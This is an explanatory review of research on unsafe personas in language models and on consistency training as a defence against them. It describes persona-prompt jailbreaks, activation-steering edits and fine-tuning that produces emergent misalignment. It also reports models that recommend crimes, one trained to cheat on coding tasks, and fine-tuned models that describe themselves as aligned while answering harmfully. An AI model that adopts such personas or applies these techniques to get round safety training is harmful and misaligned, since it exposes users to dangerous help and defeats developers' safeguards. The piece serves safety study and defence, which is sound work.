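# Unsafe personas in instruction-tuned language models, and whether consistency training suppresses them

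## Personas, the trained assistant and the idea of consistency training

A persona is a recognisable character, with its own identity, values and manner, that a large language model expresses in its answers. Most users meet only the helpful, harmless assistant that developers train a chatbot to play. The same model can also answer as a pirate, a tax lawyer or a dictator, and some of these characters will give help that the assistant refuses. Consistency training, one proposed defence, trains a model to respond to a request in the same way whether or not the prompt also contains text that encourages it to adopt another persona.

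### How one character becomes the default

A language model starts as a predictor of text. In pretraining, developers run a huge body of documents through a neural network and adjust its parameters so that it gives high probability to the next token (a word or word fragment). To predict human writing well, the network needs some model of the writer. For example, to continue a quarrel on a web forum, it has to track what each participant wants and how each of them talks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build their account of AI assistants on this observation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a great many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim that the idea is original, but their statement of it has become a common starting point.

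*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across the documents of one speaker. Behaviour can vary with the setting, as when someone writes formally at work and casually to friends, but the values must stay the same. By this definition, a chatbot that refuses to help with a crime in ordinary conversation but helps cheerfully when a user addresses it as a gangster has changed its values as well as its tone.

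The later training is called post-training. Developers train the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters so that the assistant responds as people would like. They may use example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards for well-rated answers (reinforcement learning). The result is an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests, refuses harmful ones and speaks as the assistant unless something moves it out of that role. Some developers now explicitly train the assistant's character. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists both safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant as an "invariant", a principle that no system, developer or user message should override.

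### Why the other characters remain

Post-training seems to make a model default to one of the characters it has learned, without removing the others. Part of the evidence comes from inside the network. These models are transformers, in which each token has a long list of numbers that every layer takes as input and adds to. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values are among the model's activations.

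Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three instruction-tuned models to play 275 roles, averaged the residual-stream activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which the roles differ most. The leading direction ran from ghosts and bards at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant sat almost at the consultant end, and nearer the middle on the other main directions. Nearly identical directions appeared when they ran the same answers through the pretrained-only version of Gemma 2 27B. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for four character traits are present within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and keep most of their steering power in the finished assistant.

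Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question. Given the question alone, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time, depending on the model. With the persona prompt in front, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. These higher figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that a model under attack answers instead of refusing.

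There were too many answers to read by hand, so a second language model, the judge, read each question and answer and labelled the answer harmful or not. On a sample of 200, the judge agreed with a human 91.6% of the time. Disagreement on one answer in twelve can't explain a jump from 4.5% to 65%, but it would matter a good deal when comparing two defences a few points apart.

A model can leave the assistant persona without becoming unsafe. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, Lu and colleagues had the model play a role in one turn and asked it a harmful question in the next. The role's distance from the assistant persona correlated only moderately with harmful answers (r between 0.39 and 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

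Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully selection from a stock of characters learned in pretraining explains the assistant. They also warn that the internal features researchers can interpret may be disproportionately the ones that survive from pretraining, which would make the theory look better supported than it is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters passed the characters' habits on to the assistant, including arbitrary ones such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Pretraining is unlikely to have supplied a character with that habit, so later training can apparently add new traits to the assistant as well as choose among old ones. The safety concern requires only the weaker claim that unsafe characters are available and the default persona suppresses them only weakly.

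### Four routes to an unsafe persona

The simplest way to elicit a persona is to describe a character in the system prompt or a user's message and tell the model to answer as that character. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a persona can score low under the default assistant prompt and high as soon as a prompt requests it. A safety test that uses only the default prompt will miss such a persona.

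Facts in the context can also lead a model to adopt a persona, without any instruction to play one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts containing short biographical statements that are individually innocuous but together identify a person, whose outlook the model may then take on.

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, without changing the text. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives the operation as h′ = h + λv, where h is the residual-stream activation at some layer and token, v is a vector that points towards the persona, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The experimenters built v from answers that fit an unsafe persona and answers that did not, and added it at every token position. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which anyone has once a developer publishes the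 weights.

Fine-tuning changes the parameters themselves. A narrow set of bad examples can produce broadly harmful behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain this by proposing that training makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would have written the training answers. Most experiments of this kind use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 learns two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total and adds their product to the original, instead of changing all 16.8 million entries. The add-on can be switched off again, which will be useful below.

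A model can also drift out of the assistant persona when no one is attacking it. Lu and colleagues saw this in simulated conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about AI, while the models stayed close to their default persona when helping with coding and writing.

### The general objective

Consistency training is a family of methods, and Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the family as one quantity for training to minimise:

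L(θ) = E [ d( f(x, t₁), f(x, t₂) ) ]

Here x is the underlying request, and t₁ and t₂ are two versions of it, such as the request alone (the clean prompt) and the request with a persona description added (the wrapped prompt). The function f is a chosen measurement of the model as it processes a version, such as its probabilities over possible answers or its activations. It depends on the model's parameters θ, which training adjusts. The distance d is zero when the two measurements agree and grows as they differ more. E is the average over the requests and pairs of versions in the training data.

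Much of the formula's appeal is that it doesn't refer to a correct answer, so no one has to write or label the right response to each prompt. For the same reason, the results depend on choices the formula leaves open.

Consistency training requires choosing which versions of a prompt to pair, and it teaches the model to treat the difference between them as irrelevant. This suits personas induced by roles or facts, because both are text added to a request. It suits personas induced by steering or fine-tuning less well, because those methods alter the network that processes the prompt, and earlier training on pairs of prompts gives no direct protection against that. Even with roles and facts, a model can minimise any consistency objective by ignoring the added text altogether, as Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*.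 In their multiple-choice tests, hints that named the right answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. By the same logic, a model that learns to disregard persona descriptions might stop playing the harmless character that a novelist asked for.

Consistency training also requires choosing what to compare and which distance d to use. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the words of the answer, and activation consistency training (ACT) works on the residual stream. Gautam and colleagues add variants that compare states inside other parts of each layer. The choice of d depends on what is compared, because word probabilities need a different distance from activation vectors.

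As written, the formula is symmetric, so a model could satisfy it by behaving as badly on the clean prompt as on the wrapped one. In practice, experimenters fix the clean side as a reference and train only the wrapped side towards it. Gautam and colleagues switch the LoRA add-on off to get the original model's internal states on the clean prompt, then switch it on to train on the wrapped one, so a single set of weights serves as both teacher and student.

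Consistency training methods that share the same underlying idea can also differ in which answers they train on. BCT collects the model's clean-prompt answers once, before training, and fine-tunes on them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write its own answers to the wrapped prompt during training. A frozen copy of the model, given the clean prompt, then scores each token by how likely the copy would have been to write it. In the paper's tests of sycophancy, where a user asserts a wrong answer, models agreed with the user 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after the fixed-answer method and 8.1% after the paper's own method.

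### One request under two prompts

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 98% of the time when the user asks plainly, and 40% of the time when the prompt adds a persona. Count every reply as either a refusal or an answer. A common choice of d for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. For each outcome, take its probability under the reference, multiply by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and add up the results. With the clean prompt as the reference:

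0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.60) ≈ 0.878 − 0.068 = 0.81 nats

A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. Because the clean side is frozen, training can reduce the divergence only by moving the refusal rate under the persona towards 98%. The divergence is about 0.05 nats when that rate reaches 90% and zero when it reaches 98%, by which point attack success has fallen from 60% to 2%.

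Now leave everything as it was except the plain refusal rate, and set that to 30%:

0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.40) + 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.60) ≈ −0.086 + 0.108 = 0.02 nats

The divergence is small, but training now lowers the persona's refusal rate from 40% to 30%, where the divergence is zero. Attack success rises from 60% to 70%. The persona had been making this model slightly safer, and the same objective, working as intended, removes that benefit.

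Africa and Mani write that "consistency is not the same as correctness". The method's safety depends on how the model responds to the clean prompt, and Han and colleagues explicitly assume that the model already behaves well on one member of each pair. That looks reasonable for ordinary instruction-tuned models, given that Lu and colleagues measured harmful answer rates of 0.5% to 4.5% on plain prompts. There is much less support for the assumption when earlier fine-tuning has damaged the model. The arithmetic also only locates the minimum, and a real training run may stop short of it or change behaviour on prompts that were never in the data.

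KL divergence also depends on which prompt is the reference. With the wrapped prompt as the reference, the first example comes to 1.68 nats instead of 0.81. The minimum is in the same place either way when there are only two outcomes, but a real model can word a refusal in countless ways, so the direction can matter. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) uses the clean prompt as the reference, on the ground that the reverse direction may collapse the model's replies onto a single stock safe answer. Han and colleagues use the reverse direction. *Disentangling Intent from Role* also adds training on preferred answers, because consistency alone doesn't show the model which behaviour is safe.

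A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on agreement between prompts. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), which studies models that take audio as well as text, therefore reports accuracy alongside consistency. It also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A frozen reference guards against over-refusal only for the kinds of request in the training data. If every training pair contains a harmful request, the loss does not penalize a refusal to explain how vaccines work. The same trade-off appears in released models, including ones made safe by other kinds of training. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

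## Fine-tuning on bad advice and the persona it brings out

Fine-tuning threatens consistency training more directly than the other routes to an unsafe persona, because consistency training uses the model's answer to the clean prompt as its reference, and fine-tuning can change that answer. Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples also behaves harmfully on topics those examples didn't cover. Many teams have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. They disagree about whether the training brings out a harmful character that the model could already play, or damages the model's ability to play characters at all.

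### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. When asked about topics unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued for enslaving humans.

They had a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a condition that excluded garbled text. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that their misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Several later experiments use the eight questions, so their percentages are a poor guide to how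 often an ordinary user would see a harmful answer.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code, but reworded the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code had hardly changed, so the difference presumably lay in what the answers implied about the assistant giving them. (Inoculation prompting, which names the bad trait in the training prompt, relies on a similar idea.)

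The effect varies a good deal between models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with the original insecure code and a matched set of secure code. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code, and was 93.6 after secure code. GPT-4o's score fell only to 67.7 after insecure code. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Turner and colleagues that, among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the variants built for coding.

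The security-course control may not carry over to smaller models either. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the security-course versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. If intent explained the misalignment, the insecure-code versions should have had the higher rates.

### From bad code to bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied the effect at OpenAI, where they could examine GPT-4o's internals. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on training on code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer, but not on the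 correct answers, caused broad misalignment. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

Fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on obviously wrong ones. Part of that gap may come from the grading, which classed absurd or satirical replies as incoherent rather than misaligned. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary version.

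Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify in training, perhaps because the model already represents it. The reasoning text is consistent with this. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy".

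### Finding the toxic persona feature

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations in a form people can interpret more easily. It takes the activation vector h at one layer and approximates it as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, each a is the strength of that direction in the current activation, and b is a constant. The autoencoder learns to reproduce h accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Because only a few directions are active at once, a single direction often corresponds to something recognisable, and researchers call such a direction a feature. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The team trained it on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, recorded as the model processed pretraining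 text, because they hypothesised that the relevant concepts form during pretraining.

Wang and colleagues ran the models on 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the average strength of each feature. They then ranked the features by their average increase across nine models fine-tuned on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and kept the top 1,000 as candidates.

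A rise in a feature's activation could be a side effect of fine-tuning, so the researchers tested whether each candidate feature caused misalignment. They steered the original GPT-4o with each feature's direction and graded the answers, limiting the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. To interpret these features, they read the texts that activated each one most and had another model propose descriptions.

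The strongest of the ten features responds most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safety training), especially those that assign the model a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, while steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is more informative, because steering could produce harmful answers through a different mechanism from fine-tuning. The increase in this feature's activation also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

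Even so, the fine-tuned models don't seem to adopt a single villainous persona. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as satirical bad advice, mock understatement and scathing reviews. Steering towards the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering towards a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

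### How much benign data reverses the damage

A small amount of benign data reversed most of the broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps, which the paper puts at 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, due to one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, a subject unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

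Recovery was less complete in a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on benign data from another subject apparently stops the bad behaviour from spreading but does not fully remove it.

They also varied the share of bad examples in a fixed total of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. Monitoring the feature might therefore warn a developer earlier than grading answers would. The share of bad data is only a rough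 measure of risk, since *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others and the worst examples differ from model to model.

### Tracing the features to web text

If these personas come from pretraining, it should be possible to find the kind of text that gave rise to them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to do so with four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice about the same subject. The bad-advice copies gave misaligned answers 16.7% to 35.0% of the time, and the good-advice copies did so at most 0.4% of the time. Comparing the two copies' features filters out changes caused by training on the subject itself.

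From the features that differed most, the experimenters picked roughly 30 per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. About a fifth of these caused emergent misalignment when used to steer aligned models. The largest effect was in Google's Gemma 3 27B, where steering with one feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62.1%, compared with 35.0% from fine-tuning. That feature activates on attempts to talk an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode.

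The 62% comes from the best of 29 features, at the best strength, in one of the four models, scored on 240 answers to the eight standard questions. Some of the answers included disclaimers that the suggestions were hypothetical. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best feature reached only 16.3%, less than fine-tuning on any of the three subjects produced.

Vetter and colleagues do have a good control for the more general claim. They drew 50 features at random from the same pool of features that had risen, and steered with those. The random features averaged 0.2% misaligned answers or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. (These averages cover Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, and not the model with the 62% result.)

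Steering could also reduce misalignment in fine-tuned models. In one case, fine-tuning on bad medical advice had weakened a Llama feature connected with the model's statements about its role as an assistant. Strengthening that feature again cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each one activated the harmful features. The developers haven't published the models' pretraining data, so the pages came from an open corpus that is probably similar. The top pages included fan pages about villains, accounts of coercive control and opinionated political blogs. For the sarcasm features, the subject hardly mattered as long as the tone was cynical or mocking.

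Fine-tuning on this human-written text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. When GPT-4o-mini tidied the pages into answers to matching questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini used the same pages only as inspiration for new questions and answers, Gemma 3 reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. New questions and answers inspired by random pages gave 4.0%.

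Both the subject matter and the way the training examples present it therefore contribute. Vetter and colleagues do not determine how much of the effect of presentation comes from the question-and-answer structure and how much from the style of model-written text. Their ranking shows only which pages activate a feature now, and showing that such pages created it would require pretraining a model without them.

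### A persona subspace before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the harmful persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf generated an answer and had the model read it twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so differences in the residual stream had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects and, for each subject, kept the subspace defined by the four directions that captured most of the difference.

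The persona subspaces from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random subspaces of the same size would overlap by about 0.0008, because the residual stream in this model has 5,120 dimensions. Differences in writing style gave an even larger overlap between subjects (0.80), but about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, which suggests that the persona subspace is not just style.

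Two interventions tested whether the subspace matters for emergent misalignment:

- Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.
- Adding it to the untouched model produced more misaligned answers as the strength of the edit rose, up to 45.4%. A random vector of the same length produced none.

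The 0.0% is weaker evidence than it seems. With the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow kind of bad advice in its training data, and its score for giving that advice fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention might have removed the capacity to represent any character, rather than a misaligned persona in particular. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model as it answered eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%).

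These experiments support the claim that the structure exists before harmful fine-tuning, but only in one model of one size. They can't show that the structure comes from pretraining, because Nadaf started from an instruction-tuned model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* makes that origin more plausible, since it found trait directions very early in the pretraining of a different model, OLMo-3.

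### Predicting how far a persona spreads

A developer who finds unsafe answers in one subject would like to know how common they are in others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* examined this in five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. The experimenters fine-tuned them to give unsafe or sycophantic advice in one subject, with many different training settings, and then measured the same behaviour elsewhere. The rate in the training subject (p_in) and the rate in another subject (p_out) roughly followed this relationship:

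Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 16% into −1. The experimenters estimated the constants α and β from the data for each pair of subjects.

In an invented example, α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. If half of a model's answers are unsafe in the training subject, the right-hand side is −0.5, which corresponds to 31% unsafe answers in the other subject. If 84% are unsafe in the training subject, the right-hand side is 0.1, which corresponds to 54% in the other subject.

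When the experimenters fitted one line to all five models, R² was at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of subjects. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) In a harder test, they predicted the behaviour of a model left out of the fit, and the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The forecast for unsafe advice is therefore useful but rough, and it requires first fine-tuning the model and measuring its behaviour in the training subject.

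Common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as weight decay (which penalises large parameters) or a lower LoRA rank, mostly moved models along the same line. They reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour by making the model learn less of it. Training only the last three layers gave a flatter line than training only the first three for all ten pairs of subjects with unsafe advice. In the example, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the 54% to 46%. But if α stays the same, lowering β raises the predicted spread when p_in is below 50%. The paper claims a benefit only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

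In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to predict which questions would draw evil answers after fine-tuning. They measured how far each test question was from the average training question. After fine-tuning, the model gave more evil answers to questions nearer that average. The rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so predictions for single questions are probably worse.

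Li and colleagues found no such relationship with distance when they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. This seems right if a switch means the model plays the same character in every conversation. The data could still fit a partial switch, in which fine-tuning makes the harmful character more likely mainly in conversations that resemble the training examples.

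### Switch or collapse

Differences between fine-tuned models also count against a single evil persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, always chose the aligned description, although they too gave many harmful answers. A deceptive persona would also claim to be aligned, so this doesn't rule out a switch to another persona, but the six datasets can't all have brought out the same one.

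Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning may also cause persona-model collapse, in which it damages the internal mechanisms that a model uses to represent characters and keep them apart. Some of the harmful behavior would then come from the model no longer representing the assistant clearly, in addition to any that comes from a switch to a distinct harmful persona. In their view, both could occur in the same model.

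Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each character rated 30 items about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. It also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so much of the change came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure code. Both kinds of training also made characters less consistent when they answered the same question again. Across four model families, the stability measure fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code.

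The contrast was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings went from 30% to 60% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 27% after fine-tuning on secure code. General incompetence is unlikely to explain the increase, because no model family scored detectably lower on a broad knowledge test. The GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code also made no mistakes in 300 trials of a lookup task with the same answer format.

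Other results fit the collapse hypothesis less well. After training on insecure code, the average answers of different characters moved 70% further apart on Costa and Vicente's measure. If the model were losing its ability to tell characters apart, one might expect their answers to converge. Costa and Vicente attribute the increase to the shift towards extreme ratings, which is possible, but then the questionnaires are better evidence that the characters became cruder than that the model confuses them.

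The internal evidence comes from Qwen3-235B. Costa and Vicente recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters occupy:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, and variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6. Moving every character towards evil by the same amount would leave the ratio unchanged, so a fall is evidence of something other than a uniform shift. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratio at the final layer was 10.5% below the original model's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only about half a percentage point. Each condition had only one training run, which is weak evidence for a general claim about damaged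 representations.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, offer evidence for the persona switch. They fine-tuned two open models on answers written in an evil character and, as a separate comparison, on ordinary incorrect advice. The evil-character models became much more misaligned and kept nearly all their general knowledge, so a model can acquire a harmful character without broad damage. But their training examples displayed the evil character openly. The incorrect advice, which is closer to the usual emergent misalignment experiment, produced almost no misalignment in either model.

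### Evidence that would separate the two

If fine-tuning only switches the character the model plays by default, the model should answer much as before when told to play the tour guide. If it instead causes a collapse, damaging the mechanism the model uses to play any character, its answers as the tour guide should get worse too. The questionnaire results favour a collapse, but a strong villain persona that affects every role could produce the same results. Costa and Vicente have one piece of evidence against such a persona. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings for care and fairness, whereas the insecure models' ratings for both stayed high. This rules out the villains they tried, but not every possible one.

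They propose a more decisive experiment, which would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the original model's questionnaire answers for many characters. Researchers would then test it on characters and questions left out of training. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct and stable, a switch could occur without a collapse. If preserving the characters prevented the harm, collapse would look more like a cause of the harm.

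A simpler test would be to steer up the toxic persona feature in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, then give it the same questionnaires. Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't damage what the model learned about characters. If the model still gave extreme and unstable answers, they would be a symptom of the harmful persona and not evidence of separate damage.

Re-alignment offers another check. If training on 120 benign examples stopped the harmful answers but left the tour guide's ratings extreme and erratic, the two problems would be at least partly independent. If both problems went away together after so little training, it would be hard to argue that the model had lost its ability to represent characters.

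## Personas assigned by a prompt or by editing activations

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) reported that assigning ChatGPT a persona could make its output more toxic. Prompting and activation steering are easier to apply and undo than fine-tuning. Most safety tests of personas use only prompts. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same personas to the same models by prompting and by steering, and found that a persona can look safe under one and dangerous under the other.

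### Twenty-five personas and three methods

The personas are based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten personas have one trait set high or low and the rest moderate. Another ten combine traits, such as the "conscientious cooperator" (high in conscientiousness and agreeableness) and the "reckless antagonist" (low in both). Four represent the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, separately and in combination. The last is a neutral assistant, for comparison.

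Li and colleagues imposed the personas in three ways:

- System prompting puts a description of about 50 words before the conversation.
- Few-shot prompting adds five sample exchanges in which the persona talks about harmless everyday matters.
- Activation steering adds vectors for the persona's traits to the residual stream.

To find the steering vectors, they constructed 200 pairs of sentences for each trait. The two sentences in a pair had similar length, topic and structure, but one expressed the trait strongly and the other expressed its opposite. They ran both through the model, took the difference between the activations, averaged the 200 differences and scaled the result to length 1. The edit to the residual stream h has the same form as the steering formula given earlier, with several trait vectors in place of one:

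h′ = h + α Σ dₜvₜ

Here vₜ is the vector for trait t, dₜ is +1 for a high trait and −1 for a low one, and α sets the strength. Moderate traits contribute nothing. The edit therefore adds the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors for the conscientious cooperator and subtracts them for the reckless antagonist. In Llama-3.1-8B, the experimenters applied the edit at eight of the 32 layers.

Li and colleagues tested each persona on about 380 harmful requests in eight domains: medicine, finance, computer security, misinformation, violence, privacy, bias, and manipulation. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled the answers. On a sample of 1,500 answers, it matched the majority verdict of three automated judges (itself included) 90.5% of the time. Three people also labelled 100 answers, but Li and colleagues report only how well the people agreed with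 one another, not with Llama Guard.

The main experiment covered four models and 5,568 conditions, each a single run of one persona, by one method, in one domain. That number overstates the variety of the evidence, because the experimenters ran every prompted combination three times, at a setting that makes a model's output almost the same each time. There were about 2,400 distinct combinations. A smaller, separate experiment tested two more models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

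### Differences between models

The average attack success rates, with the neutral persona shown separately, were:

| Model | Neutral prompt | System prompting | Few-shot prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

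Steering was by far the most dangerous method for Llama, and system prompting was the most dangerous for the other three. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma and the larger Qwen model have safety mechanisms that withstand steering. Alternatively, the steering may have barely changed those models. Gemma's rate under steering was almost the same as its neutral rate and hardly varied between personas (9.5% to 11.7%). Li and colleagues used α = 1 in every model, but activations are larger in some models than in others, so adding a vector of length 1 can change one model much more than another. Llama was the only model in which they checked that steering expressed the personas about as strongly as prompting did.

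Some dangerous personas also don't show up in the averages. In Qwen3.5-9B, a "competitive achiever" (high conscientiousness and extraversion, low agreeableness) had an attack success rate of 10.0% under system prompting and 44.5% under steering. A developer who tested only prompting because it was more dangerous on average would have missed the risk under steering.

Few-shot prompting lowered the rate sharply in Llama and Gemma. The harmless sample exchanges, rather than a weaker persona, probably caused some of this drop, since Llama's rate was 2.8% with neutral exchanges and no persona. But some trace of the personas may have remained in the prompts for that control. The experimenters ran the control once for each of the 25 personas, supposedly with the persona removed, yet the rate still ranged from 0.6% to 9.1% and was highest for low conscientiousness.

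### Safe under a prompt, unsafe under steering

These are the attack success rates for some of the personas in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Persona | System prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 2.7% | 72.3% |
| Conscientious cooperator | 3.7% | 81.8% |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| Reckless antagonist | 19.7% | 73.0% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% |
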